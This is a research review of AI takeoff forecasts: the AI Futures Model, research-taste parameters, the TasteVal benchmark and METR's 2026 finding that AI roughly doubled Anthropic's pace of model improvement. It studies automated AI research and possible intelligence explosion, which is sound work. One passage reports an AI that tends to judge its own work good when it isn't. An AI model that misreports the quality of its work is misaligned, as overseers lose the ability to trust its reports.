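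The median run is close to the boundary. With everything else unchanged, raising the slope from 2.1 to about 2.7 would make m equal β. At Kokotajlo's median of 3, m would be 0.35 and each doubling would take about 7% less time than the last. Two forecasters who work together and have seen the same evidence therefore get opposite answers about whether taste alone can keep progress accelerating. Matching AI 2027 would require a slope of about 5.5.

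In simulations with Lifland's parameter ranges, successive doublings get faster in 38% of runs, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in AI 2027. Runs where a superhuman coder arrives early also tend to have fast takeoffs. Among those where it arrives in 2027, 35% speed up more sharply than AI 2027's median. Early arrival and fast takeoff go together partly because the same settings make AI more helpful both before and after the superhuman coder arrives, and partly because the developers built in a correlation between how fast coding improves and how fast research taste improves. Kokotajlo doubts that early arrival and fast takeoff go together in reality, since a company that automates research late will have far more chips by then.

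The condition applies only once AI makes all the research decisions. Before that, the feedback is weaker because the company's taste is still partly human. When the AI is as good as the median researcher, improving its taste by 1% improves the company's average by only about 0.4%, rising to 0.8% when the AI is one standard deviation above the median. At the median level, better taste offsets only about a third of the slowdown from harder ideas, so most of the acceleration early in the gap has to come from coding and new chips, even in a run that ends with an explosion.

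### Why the coding date moved by five years

Lifland's median parameters put the superhuman coder (SC) in January 2027 in the simpler version of AI 2027's timelines model, and in December 2031 in the new one. Both figures assume that each doubling of AI's time horizon takes less effective compute than the last. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides the five years roughly as follows:

| Change to the model | Delay |
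|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the SC arrives | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the growth of time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in the company's compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute limits research | 1 year |

The first item combines the correction for diminishing returns to research with a change in how the model treats the years between today's AI and the SC. The old model assumed that AI halfway to the SC, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, would give half of the SC's speedup on a logarithmic scale. If the SC made research five times faster, AI at the halfway point would make it 2.2 times faster. In the new model, most of the benefit comes late, because the tasks that AI cannot yet do hold back the rest. A bug in the old model caused about half of the difference in these early speedups, and the choice of method caused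 the other half.

About 0.6 years of the five-year delay comes from 80% time horizons growing more slowly than Lifland's old parameters predicted, and even that estimate leaves out a strong result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the 50% horizon. The rest comes mainly from changes in the forecasters' modelling rather than from slower progress in AI. The comparison also uses the old model's earliest date. If each doubling of the time horizon had taken the same amount of effective compute in the old model, it would have given September 2028, and the delay would be three and a quarter years.

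The forecasters' expectations changed less than the model's forecasts did, because they had never fully believed the old model. In April 2025 Lifland expected the SC in 2030, about a year and a half after the later of the forecasts from the old model's two versions. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their medians for artificial general intelligence, which they equate with AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (TED-AI). Lifland's median moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 that July, after corrections to the old model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. By January 2026 it was the start of 2035. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

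### What changed after the superhuman coder

None of the four items in the table concerns research taste. The time from the SC to superintelligence also got longer, but for a separate reason, and adding the two changes together as one "delay" would hide it. The new model gives a 38% chance that this stretch is at least as short as AI 2027's median. (The share of runs in which taste alone sustains acceleration is also 38%, but the two figures measure different things.)

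The Project attributes the longer takeoff mostly to the slope, the rate at which AI's taste improves. How fast the doublings come also depends on the gap between top and median researchers and on how quickly ideas get harder to find. AI 2027 already had an explicit estimate of the gap between researchers, and the new model's value for how quickly ideas get harder to find is fairly favourable to fast progress, so the main difference is the slope. The Project now took the slope from historical data, whereas AI 2027 worked backwards from its guess about how long people would need to get from an SC to a SAR, so that guess also set the speed of progress after the SAR.

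Growth in compute has the opposite effect. AI 2027's takeoff forecast assumed that the company got no new chips after the SC, while the AI Futures Model lets compute keep growing. A run in which research taste cannot sustain acceleration can therefore still reach superintelligence, but more slowly. As a result, the new model gives less weight than the old one to both very fast and very slow takeoffs.

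Lifland nevertheless thinks the model's takeoff is too slow, because it leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Companies with vast amounts of AI labour might also turn to research that needs fewer experiments. With Lifland's parameters, the model gives a 43% chance of getting from AC to ASI in under three years, while Lifland's own estimate is 60%. By January 2026, Lifland expected the AC a year and a half later than the model's median, and TED-AI a year and a half earlier. Lifland's judgement therefore shortens the gap between the two medians by three years, which changes the forecast more than many of the parameters do.

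### Averages and extrapolations

The commenter who wrote out the equations doubted that a company's taste is the average of its researchers' taste. The best few people set directions that everybody else follows, so they probably contribute disproportionately. A developer agreed that another way of combining researchers' taste would be better, and said the team had meant to try one but ran out of time. A faithful version would need a separate compute budget for each person and AI. The model also ignores the possibility that human and AI taste complement each other, so that a mixed team chooses better than either would alone.

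The objection affects how quickly a company would cross the gap. If the best researcher already makes all the important decisions, an AI with median taste would add nothing, and AI's taste would help research little until the AI was nearly a SAR. The company would then cross the gap more slowly than the model predicts, and the jump at the end would be smaller because the human company would have been better to begin with. If people and AI complement each other, though, the benefits would start earlier.

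The same commenter questioned the formula that turns standard deviations into better ideas. It implies that an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would get 50 times as much from each experiment (3.7 cubed). No such researcher has been observed, and experiments that good may not exist. The developer replied that the full model limits taste, so growth is slower than exponential far above the human range, and that the exponential is a good approximation within that range. A survey of twelve people gives the approximation some support. Their answers imply that a standard deviation of skill is worth about the same between the 90th percentile and the top as between the median and the top.

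The twelve answers are weak evidence, as the developer acknowledged, and they cover only the human range. That range is enough for modeling the gap, because a SAR needs only to match the best human. The 50-fold ideas matter for the explosion afterwards, and the forecast of that explosion depends on a curve that nobody can yet check against data.

Similar doubts apply to experiment throughput. The throughput estimates come from asking what human researchers would do with ten times the compute, or with unlimited coding labour. A superhuman researcher might run each experiment with far less compute, or coordinate large teams better than people can. The developer agreed that the model should ideally penalise large numbers of AI workers differently from large numbers of people. The model also originally let new software take effect before any model had been trained on it, a simplification the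 Project changed in Lifland and colleagues' August 2026 update.

It is also possible that coding and taste are two ends of a single range from small tasks to large ones, rather than separate skills. AI would then progress gradually from one to the other, and the gap would depend on how fast AI learns to handle larger tasks. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) does not separate the two. It adapts the 33-parameter AI Futures Model into a smaller model with deliberately cautious assumptions and no separate equation for taste. The smaller model's median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032.

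## February to August 2026: replacing guesses with measurements of taste and speedup

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 predicted when coding would be automated by extrapolating time horizons, and based its estimate of how fast research taste improves on other skills. Over the following months, forecasters looked for more direct evidence on both. The first alternative left out research taste.

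### A model that merges coding and taste

Thomas Kwa of METR objected to how much the AI Futures Model depends on time horizons. One of its parameters sets whether each doubling of the horizon takes more or less progress than the last. According to METR, this parameter alone could move the automated coder (AC) from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thinks time horizons are too poorly defined to settle its value, and in February 2026 published a model that does without them. It has only eight parameters, and two main equations:

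growth rate of S = [L / (1 − f)]^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

f = 1 / (1 + [E / (C × S)]^v)

S is software efficiency, L is human labour, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. E is the effective compute at which that share reaches half, and v sets how steeply the share rises. People work only on the tasks that AI cannot do, so when AI does three-quarters of the research tasks, each remaining task gets four times the labour. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find.

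Kwa calls the parameter values educated guesses. In the model, AI could do between a quarter and a half of research tasks in January 2026, and raising the share from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. The share never reaches 100%, so the model's median date of late 2032 is for reaching 99%.

That date is most sensitive to v and β. It falls after 2036 only if going from 50% to 73% takes more than about 37 times the effective compute. A β of 0.9, near the top of Kwa's range, gives 2034. The relative weight of labour and compute has little effect, because both grow quickly. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it.

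The model has no gap between automated coding and automated research, but one can estimate a gap by assuming where coding ends on the curve, as with Davidson's model. If coding is the easiest 90% of research, the gap is the time needed to go from 90% to 99%. At the midpoint of Kwa's range, that takes about 900 times as much effective compute, or 2.7 years at the growth rates of January 2026, which Kwa puts at fivefold a year for software and 2.6-fold for compute. If coding is only the easiest half, reaching 99% takes about five years. Automation would shorten both times, and slower growth in chips would lengthen them.

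Kwa treats early research taste as continuous with the planning that coding requires, and the model ignores taste beyond that. It therefore can't represent an AI that codes very well but chooses experiments badly, and it omits the benefit of choosing them well. With Kwa's exponents, 99% automation makes research only 1.6 to 5 times as fast as it would be with the same people and chips but no AI, whereas AI 2027 assumed 25 times for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). Kwa acknowledges that superhuman taste could make takeoff faster than the model predicts.

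The model's advantage is that researchers could measure its inputs, for instance by timing people with and without AI. It also shows how far growing compute and partial automation would go by themselves. In most simulations, software becomes between a thousand and ten million times as efficient by 2035, even though AI never fully automates the research or develops superhuman taste.

### What easily checked coding leaves out

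Merging the two skills is reasonable if they improve together. Ryan Greenblatt's spring 2026 post for Redwood Research gives reasons to doubt that they do, based on seeing AI complete software projects that would take people months. The same evidence still led Greenblatt to raise the estimated probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%.

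The projects were easy to check and needed few new ideas. Redwood Research notes that, by default, not much AI research is like that. The exceptions include building internal tools, writing a fast version of an experiment from a precise specification, and testing prompts against a cheap benchmark. Most machine-learning research needs either expensive tests or a fair amount of judgement, so Greenblatt expects excellence at the easily checked part to give a moderate speedup until the company runs into some other bottleneck.

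Greenblatt had also been trying to automate small AI safety projects. The system could do tasks that would take a person between a day and a few weeks, but its biggest weakness was poor judgement, including a tendency to think something was good when it wasn't. Greenblatt often compensated by having the AI do the project much more thoroughly, which meant more low-value work. This is workable when the work is mostly writing code and running it with little compute, but it is a poor substitute for taste when every extra experiment takes chips from another one.

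One commenter on the Redwood Research post suggested that AI did well on the big software projects partly because they are easy to split up and delegate, not only because developers can train AI on them. The commenter would expect less impressive results on work that is hard to delegate to a giant team whose members know little about the whole. Choosing a research direction seems to be that kind of work.

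Greenblatt's forecasts also show why subtracting one published median from another is a bad way to measure a gap. Greenblatt's median is early 2031 for parity in AI research, the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go back to the AI of 2020. The median for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything (TED-AI) is about three and a half years later. Yet Greenblatt's median for the time between the two milestones, if parity comes before 2035, is only about 1.75 years.

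On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt gave 2030 or 2031 for full automation of AI research and 2033 for AI that beats all humans on the job, but expected the second to follow the first within about a year. The dates can be further apart than the expected gap because either stage might take very long. If two stages each take one year with 60% probability and ten years with 40%, the median for each is one year. But there is only a 36% chance that both are quick, so the median for the total is eleven years. Subtracting the first stage's median from that total gives ten years for the second stage, even though its median is one year.

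### Dating the automated coder by coding uplift

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reached much the same view of time horizons as Kwa. Lifland and colleagues noted that nobody knows what horizon an AC would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They switched their preferred anchor to coding uplift, the speedup that AI gives a company's software engineers.

The simplest version of the method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Subtracting one leaves only the part of the speed that comes from AI, since an uplift of 1 means no help at all. The time until the AC is then:

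time to AC = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift today − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the AC. The doubling time applies to uplift minus one, which must grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or just over 21 months from August 2026, which would put the AC in May 2028.

The evidence for these inputs is loose. A METR study measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thinks people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. An Anthropic staff survey in April 2026 gave an average of 4. For the doubling time, the forecasters compared that survey with one from September 2025, which gave 1.25, and adjusted for Anthropic's newest model being ahead of trend. The result was about three and a half months. But the earlier survey covered only thirty of the heaviest users of Anthropic's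 coding tool and reported a median rather than an average, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Kokotajlo chose a longer doubling time partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. The table changes one input at a time:

| Input | Months to AC | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
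| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| AC needs an uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The full AI Futures Model implies a value of 32 in the median case. Kokotajlo lowered it because the model does not account for AI doing some coding tasks less efficiently than people. Even large disagreements about either level move the date by a year or less, whereas the time-horizon parameter could move it by two decades.

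In the full model, today's uplift and its doubling time determine how the share of automated coding tasks rises with effective compute, and the AC's level follows from that curve. The forecasters combine this with separate estimates from time horizons and from AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo got similar dates from all three and found this somewhat reassuring, although the forecasters admit they may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views.

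Since *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's median for the AC has moved from mid-2028 to November 2027, and Lifland's from mid-2030 to January 2030. Halstead, forecasting for the first time, gave January 2029. These forecasts now assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so not all of the change comes from new evidence about coding.

Dating the AC more accurately does little to measure the gap between it and the SAR. Because the model ties its taste curve to the AC, uplift data that move the AC forecast six months earlier move the SAR forecast earlier by about as much. Uplift could keep doubling on schedule while AI remained poor at choosing experiments. One reader of the August post doubted that uplift could even date the AC, since speeding up human coders is not evidence that AI can work without them. Under Amdahl's law, an uplift of 20 would still leave people doing a twentieth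 of the tasks.

### A direct test of experimental taste

The forecasters had also seen early results from P-Zero Research, which was building a test of research taste itself. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) published the full results in October. *TasteVal* separates taste from coding by splitting the job between two AIs. The AI being tested describes experiments and interprets the results but never writes the code. A second AI, which is the same in every run, implements and runs those experiments.

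The benchmark has eight unpublished tasks in areas such as pretraining language models, fine-tuning them and selecting their training data. In a sample task outside the benchmark, the researcher picks 500 million tokens (fragments of words) from a pool full of spam and cookie notices, which has about 5 billion tokens in nine languages. A fixed script trains a small model on the selection, and the score is how well that model predicts clean text. Each run gets 40 hours of computing on a single H100 chip, within an overall limit of 120 hours.

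Twenty-four human experts, who had recently worked at places including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, did the tasks with the same coding AI and the same budgets. They could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. If that attempt took 40 hours of computing to reach a given score and an AI reaches the same score in 20, the AI has a compute multiplier of 2. This is close to what taste means in the AI Futures Model, because getting the same result in half the time on the same hardware doubles the pace of progress.

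Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models tested, at 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Among leading models, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months (1.7 to 5) after that. Opus 5.5 cost an average of $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

The quality of the final result, measured relative to the expert's, grew more slowly. It doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of acceleration. The two trends are compatible if scores improve slowly late in a run, because a slightly better score then corresponds to many hours of computing. The multiplier is the right input for the forecasting models, but it measures how quickly AI matches experts' results and is much less informative about how far AI can surpass them.

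The transcripts show some familiar weaknesses in the models. The best human researchers began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the human experts' submissions did either, so the tasks don't show whether humans or models are better at inventing things.

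### How much depends on having a score

Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks to be easy to check. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and has little noise. The AI can also see how each attempt did on a validation set, a sample of data similar to the final test. Laboratories rarely have such a reliable measure of progress.

To see how much this mattered, Jaffe and Sherburn made "messy" versions of four tasks, with no validation set and no description of the scoring. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison with the experts is also biased against the AIs, because the experts had worked with scores.

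If hiding the score halves the multiplier for old and new models alike, it sets AI back by one doubling, which takes three months at the recent pace, and progress then continues as before. That would support the view that the gap between coding and research is short. But the messy tasks, which test what happens when an AI must build its own measure of success, still had quick experiments and a definite right answer. They can't show what happens when the answer takes months of training or years of other people's work to arrive.

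TasteVal also gives the researcher a problem to solve, so it doesn't test the ability to decide which problems are worth solving. Models do worse on tests closer to that kind of judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for guessing. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) had six models propose and rank 415 experiments, then tried to run them all. It found no clear evidence that an agent's top choice was better than the first experiment the agent had written down.

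*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) compared models' proposals with what researchers later published, and found that the models matched people on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. Agreement with human opinion or later publications is an imperfect standard, since a good idea that nobody else had would count as a miss. Still, none of these tests supports assuming that all research taste is improving as fast as the part TasteVal measures.

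### What the taste results did to the forecasts

The AI Futures Project reports that, because of the early results, Lifland raised the median slope of AI's taste from 2.1 to 2.3 human standard deviations per year of progress at the 2025 pace, and the advantage of the best researcher over the median one from 3.7 to 4. Halstead also took the results into account, with medians of 2.69 for the slope and 4.35 for the advantage. Kokotajlo kept a slope of 3, which was already higher than Lifland's and Halstead's.

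Multiplying the slope by the value of a standard deviation gives the time AI's taste takes to double, which is easier to compare with TasteVal:

| Estimate | Doubling time of AI's taste |
|---|---|
| Lifland, before August 2026 | 9 months |
| Lifland, from August 2026 | 8 months |
| Kokotajlo | 6 months |
| TasteVal, 2023 to December 2025 | 14 months |
| TasteVal, since December 2025 | 3 months |

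Lifland's change is small and falls between the two measured trends. At the 2025 pace of progress, AI would now take about 16 months, rather than 18, to go from the median researcher's taste to the best researcher's. The change has a larger effect on what follows. With the rest of the median run unchanged, each doubling of AI's speedup to research now takes about 7% longer than the last, instead of 20%, so taste alone still can't quite sustain acceleration in that run.

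Jaffe and Sherburn worked out what would happen if the recent trend continued and applied to all of research taste. Taste has recently doubled every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score over many benchmarks, whereas Kokotajlo's parameters imply about 8. Putting the faster rate into the AI Futures Model raises the probability that taste alone can sustain acceleration from 51% to 88%, and brings the median date for superintelligence forward from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast. It relies on less than a year of data and on tasks that need one chip, and it assumes that skill at choosing problems improves as fast as skill at choosing experiments.

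They also applied the trend to the model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. If AI directs all the experiments and no research money goes to people, better taste is enough to make algorithmic progress self-sustaining over most of the plausible range. If a third of the money still goes to human researchers, progress is self-sustaining only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. Fast-improving taste may therefore help a company much less while it is still partway between automated coding and automated research.

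The level of the multiplier is harder to use than the trend. If the experts were typical of researchers at AI companies, the best of about three attempts per task would on average come from someone 0.85 standard deviations above the median, whose taste is about 1.5 times the median. Opus 5.5, at 2.3 times that, would have 3.4 times the median researcher's taste, close to the 4 that now defines Lifland's best researcher. That would already put AI close to a SAR in taste, yet the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' trial still produced papers that reviewers would reject. It is more likely that taste on short, scored tasks is only part of what the model's parameter is meant to represent.

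### Time to retrain

The August update also added an explicit simulation of the leading company's training run. A better training method doesn't improve an AI model that already exists, so a company has to train a new one before its AI researchers benefit. This change makes takeoff somewhat slower with both Kokotajlo's and Lifland's parameters, and makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains the effect with a simple calculation. Suppose software efficiency has to double five times before the pace of software research doubles. To double the pace of the whole cycle, the company must also halve its training time, which it can do by using a sixth doubling to train an equally good model in half the time instead of a better model in the same time. The company therefore needs six doublings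 instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In an extreme case where one doubling would have been enough, the company needs two, and acceleration takes twice as long.

That calculation assumes companies shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up. If automation arrives suddenly, while a run still takes 100 days, the delay is much longer. In Forethought's spreadsheet model of that case, an explosion that would have taken about 5 months takes about 16. If runs start at 30 days, it takes about twice as long as it would with no retraining.

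The delay matters most for the shortest predicted gaps. AI 2027's median gap between superhuman coder and SAR is 0.3 years, enough time for roughly one training run at the present length of about three months. The SAR would have to be almost the next model the company trained, unless runs had become much shorter or the company could reach SAR through improvements that take effect immediately, such as better prompts, tools and perhaps fine-tuning.

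Halstead suspects that real research has other sequential steps that the model still leaves out. To allow for them, Halstead's forecast gives a 25% chance that getting from the AC to TED-AI takes at least six months, regardless of the simulation's results. Halstead also shortens many of the slowest takeoffs, because the model omits the possibility that AI will speed up chip design and production.

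## November 2026: measured acceleration at Anthropic and the revised forecasts

The August forecasts estimated AI's effect on research from surveys of programmers and from short benchmark tasks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, instead examined a leading AI company from the inside. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Five days later the AI Futures Project, under whose model such a large effect had looked very unlikely, brought its forecasts for automated research forward to 2027.

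### What METR saw and measured

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the data included scores for unreleased models and Anthropic's forecasts for a future one. But METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to the unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

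The main measure is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR found that AECI has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR estimates that progress has sped up by a factor of about 2, though it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Mowshowitz notes that adding the latest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that someone who saw only the public models could argue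 that progress jumped once in the spring of 2026 with no lasting change of pace.

AECI covers well-specified tasks, since a benchmark needs a way to score the answers. It can show that Anthropic's research has become more productive, whether humans or AI chose the experiments, but it is weak evidence about whether AI could choose them. This matters because progress may be unusually fast where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The last two rely heavily on software and mathematics problems with checkable answers.

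METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its broadest conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. It also warns that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

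Readers therefore have a published index to support the doubling, but must largely take the 80% on trust. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, adds that Anthropic's mid-July models may already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research.

### From a doubled pace to a factor of 1.7

The forecasting models need to know how much faster progress is with AI than it would be without. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland and colleagues put this factor at 1.7. One way to get there is to split the acceleration on a logarithmic scale:

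AI-attributable factor = 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

Alternatively, if the other causes alone would have raised the pace from 1 to 1.2, AI must have raised it from 1.2 to 2, which is again a factor of about 1.7. Both inputs are uncertain, and the first method gives these results for other values:

| Overall pace relative to before | AI causes 80% of the acceleration | AI causes half of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.2 | 1.1 |
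| 1.4 times | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2 times | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 times | 2.4 | 1.7 |

Speeding up AI progress as a whole by a factor of 1.7 requires speeding up researchers' work by much more. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, using the full doubling as an example. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted version.

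The growth of training compute did not speed up, so software must have supplied all of the increase. If software normally accounts for a share s of progress, and total progress becomes g times as fast, then:

software pace = 1 + (g − 1) / s

With g at 2, software must improve 3 times as fast as before if software normally accounts for half of progress, and 2.5 times as fast if it accounts for two-thirds. Cotra also estimates 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

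Software research in turn needs both labour and experiment compute. If the two matter equally and combine in a Cobb–Douglas function, output grows with the square root of labour when compute is fixed, so tripling the pace takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range for software progress therefore implies that AI makes researchers 4 to 9 times as fast. With a factor of 1.7 instead of 2, the labour speedup is roughly 4 to 6.

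Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Hiring and new chips used to make up for this, but they are growing no faster than before, so AI's help has to keep increasing just to hold progress at twice the old pace. Cotra suggests that a labour speedup of about 10 may now be necessary. This is as if each researcher had ten working days for every calendar day, which is worth far more than replacing each researcher with a team of ten. Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring could have given Anthropic the same speedup.

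Anthropic's staff reported something similar in informal Slack polls, using emoji reactions to say how much the latest model had sped up their work. By October the figure had reached 12. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence.

### The November forecasts

The figure of 1.7 was much higher than the AI Futures Model had forecast. Kokotajlo's version of the model forecast the fastest progress of the forecasters' August versions, but it still gave a probability of less than 4% that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November 2026. The scenario in AI 2027 reaches this level five months later. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had also predicted less, a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

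Lifland and colleagues responded with several simple extrapolations and a new use of their full model, all aimed at the superhuman AI researcher (SAR):

| Method | Arrival of the SAR |
|---|---|
| Research taste keeps improving at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Self-reported labour speedup keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's share of automated research tasks follows its trend | Late 2027 |
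| Each ECI point adds more speedup than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model, if software progress becomes self-sustaining | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match a speedup of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The taste extrapolation assumes no further acceleration. Its date is July without uncertainty about the parameters and September with it, or the other way round; the larger point is that a faster starting pace alone brings the SAR into 2027. Lifland's August estimates for taste show how much difference the pace makes to the time AI needs to reach the best researcher's level:

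| AI's taste at the start | At the 2025 pace | 1.4 times as fast | Twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below the median researcher | 21 months | 15 months | 11 months |
| Equal to the median researcher | 16 months | 12 months | 8 months |
| One standard deviation above | 11 months | 8 months | 5 months |

Counting from September 2026, the last column gives dates from about March to August 2027. These dates assume that research taste improves as fast as performance on an index of well-specified tasks. If only checkable skills have sped up, the column for the 2025 pace is the better guide to taste, and an AI that now matches the median researcher would need until early 2028.

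The extrapolation of labour speedup relies on staff reports about their own work. Lifland and colleagues think growth may be faster than exponential, but also that staff may overestimate their speedup. The same kind of data can be used to estimate when the automated coder (AC) will arrive. Lifland and colleagues' August method, with Kokotajlo's inputs and an uplift of 12 in October 2026, puts the AC in February 2027, four months later. Staff reports thus suggest a gap of more than a year between automated coding and automated research, though the polls asked about all of a person's work, and coding alone may have sped up more.

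The third method extrapolates from a graph Anthropic published of how many of its research tasks AI handles at each level of automation. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, projected that the company's Claude models would lead its internal research by mid-2027 and might come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. However, the trend may not hold for the last few tasks, which probably include choosing experiments.

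The fourth method starts from the observation that a one-point gain in the ECI now increases AI's help with research by a larger factor than it used to. If the staff reports are accurate and that factor keeps growing linearly, the SAR arrives in December 2027. If AI gave no meaningful help a year ago, the whole increase happened within twelve months, so the trend is steeper and the date moves to July.

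Most of the methods behind these dates use METR's estimate, Anthropic's internal data or both. An error in either would shift several of the dates together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods used separate data.

### What filtering the model does

The last method in the table keeps the AI Futures Model's equations and parameter ranges, runs the simulation many times and discards the runs that do not match METR's estimate for November 2026. In half of the remaining runs, the SAR arrives by February 2027. This is earlier than the date from the taste extrapolation because AI in the median remaining run already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026, and because the full model also includes the further speedup from automation.

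Lifland and colleagues then added a second condition, that AI was speeding up progress by 1.2 times in May 2026. This slows the forecast, because runs that match only the November figure tend to have climbed to it more steeply, and so continue to do so afterwards.

If AI could not yet replace a company's programmers in November 2026, a SAR by February 2027 would mean a gap of at most three months between the two milestones. That is about as short as AI 2027's median gap.

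The result also depends on the model including the real cause of the acceleration. Filtering can only select among explanations in the model, such as unusually good research taste or unusually useful coding. If Anthropic sped up for another reason, filtering will keep runs in which AI is too capable, and the forecast will be based on those runs. This is a particular danger here because filtering discards nearly all of the runs, and those that remain have parameters the forecasters considered unlikely three months earlier.

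All the forecasters now think the SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress, whereas in August even Kokotajlo gave only a 50% chance of its arrival before 2029. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. The METR assessment was the biggest single reason for the change, though the forecasters did not simply adopt the filtered result. They published quickly and warn of possible modelling errors, but think it very unlikely that these would overturn the main conclusions.

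They are much less certain why the model had been wrong. They considered changes to its parameters and structure but reached no firm conclusion. One leading candidate explanation is that programmers can work around the tasks that an AI close to being an automated coder still cannot do, which would let such an AI speed up research earlier than the model predicts.

A model that underestimates how much coding contributes can still be fitted to a speedup of 1.7 by assuming that AI has better research taste, and it will then predict that automated research is close. If the speedup came from better coding instead, AI might still need most of the improvement in taste that automated research requires.

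### More experiments, or a better training method

The first of two replies, *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), argues that experiment compute is a likely cause of much of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experiment compute, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli had earlier written an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings.

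The argument uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to:

labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Doubling experiment compute relative to its trend makes software progress about 1.37 times as fast. Tadepalli reports that in Greenblatt's model this makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, which is consistent with software accounting for about two-thirds of the total. With the extra compute, less of the observed acceleration has to come from AI.

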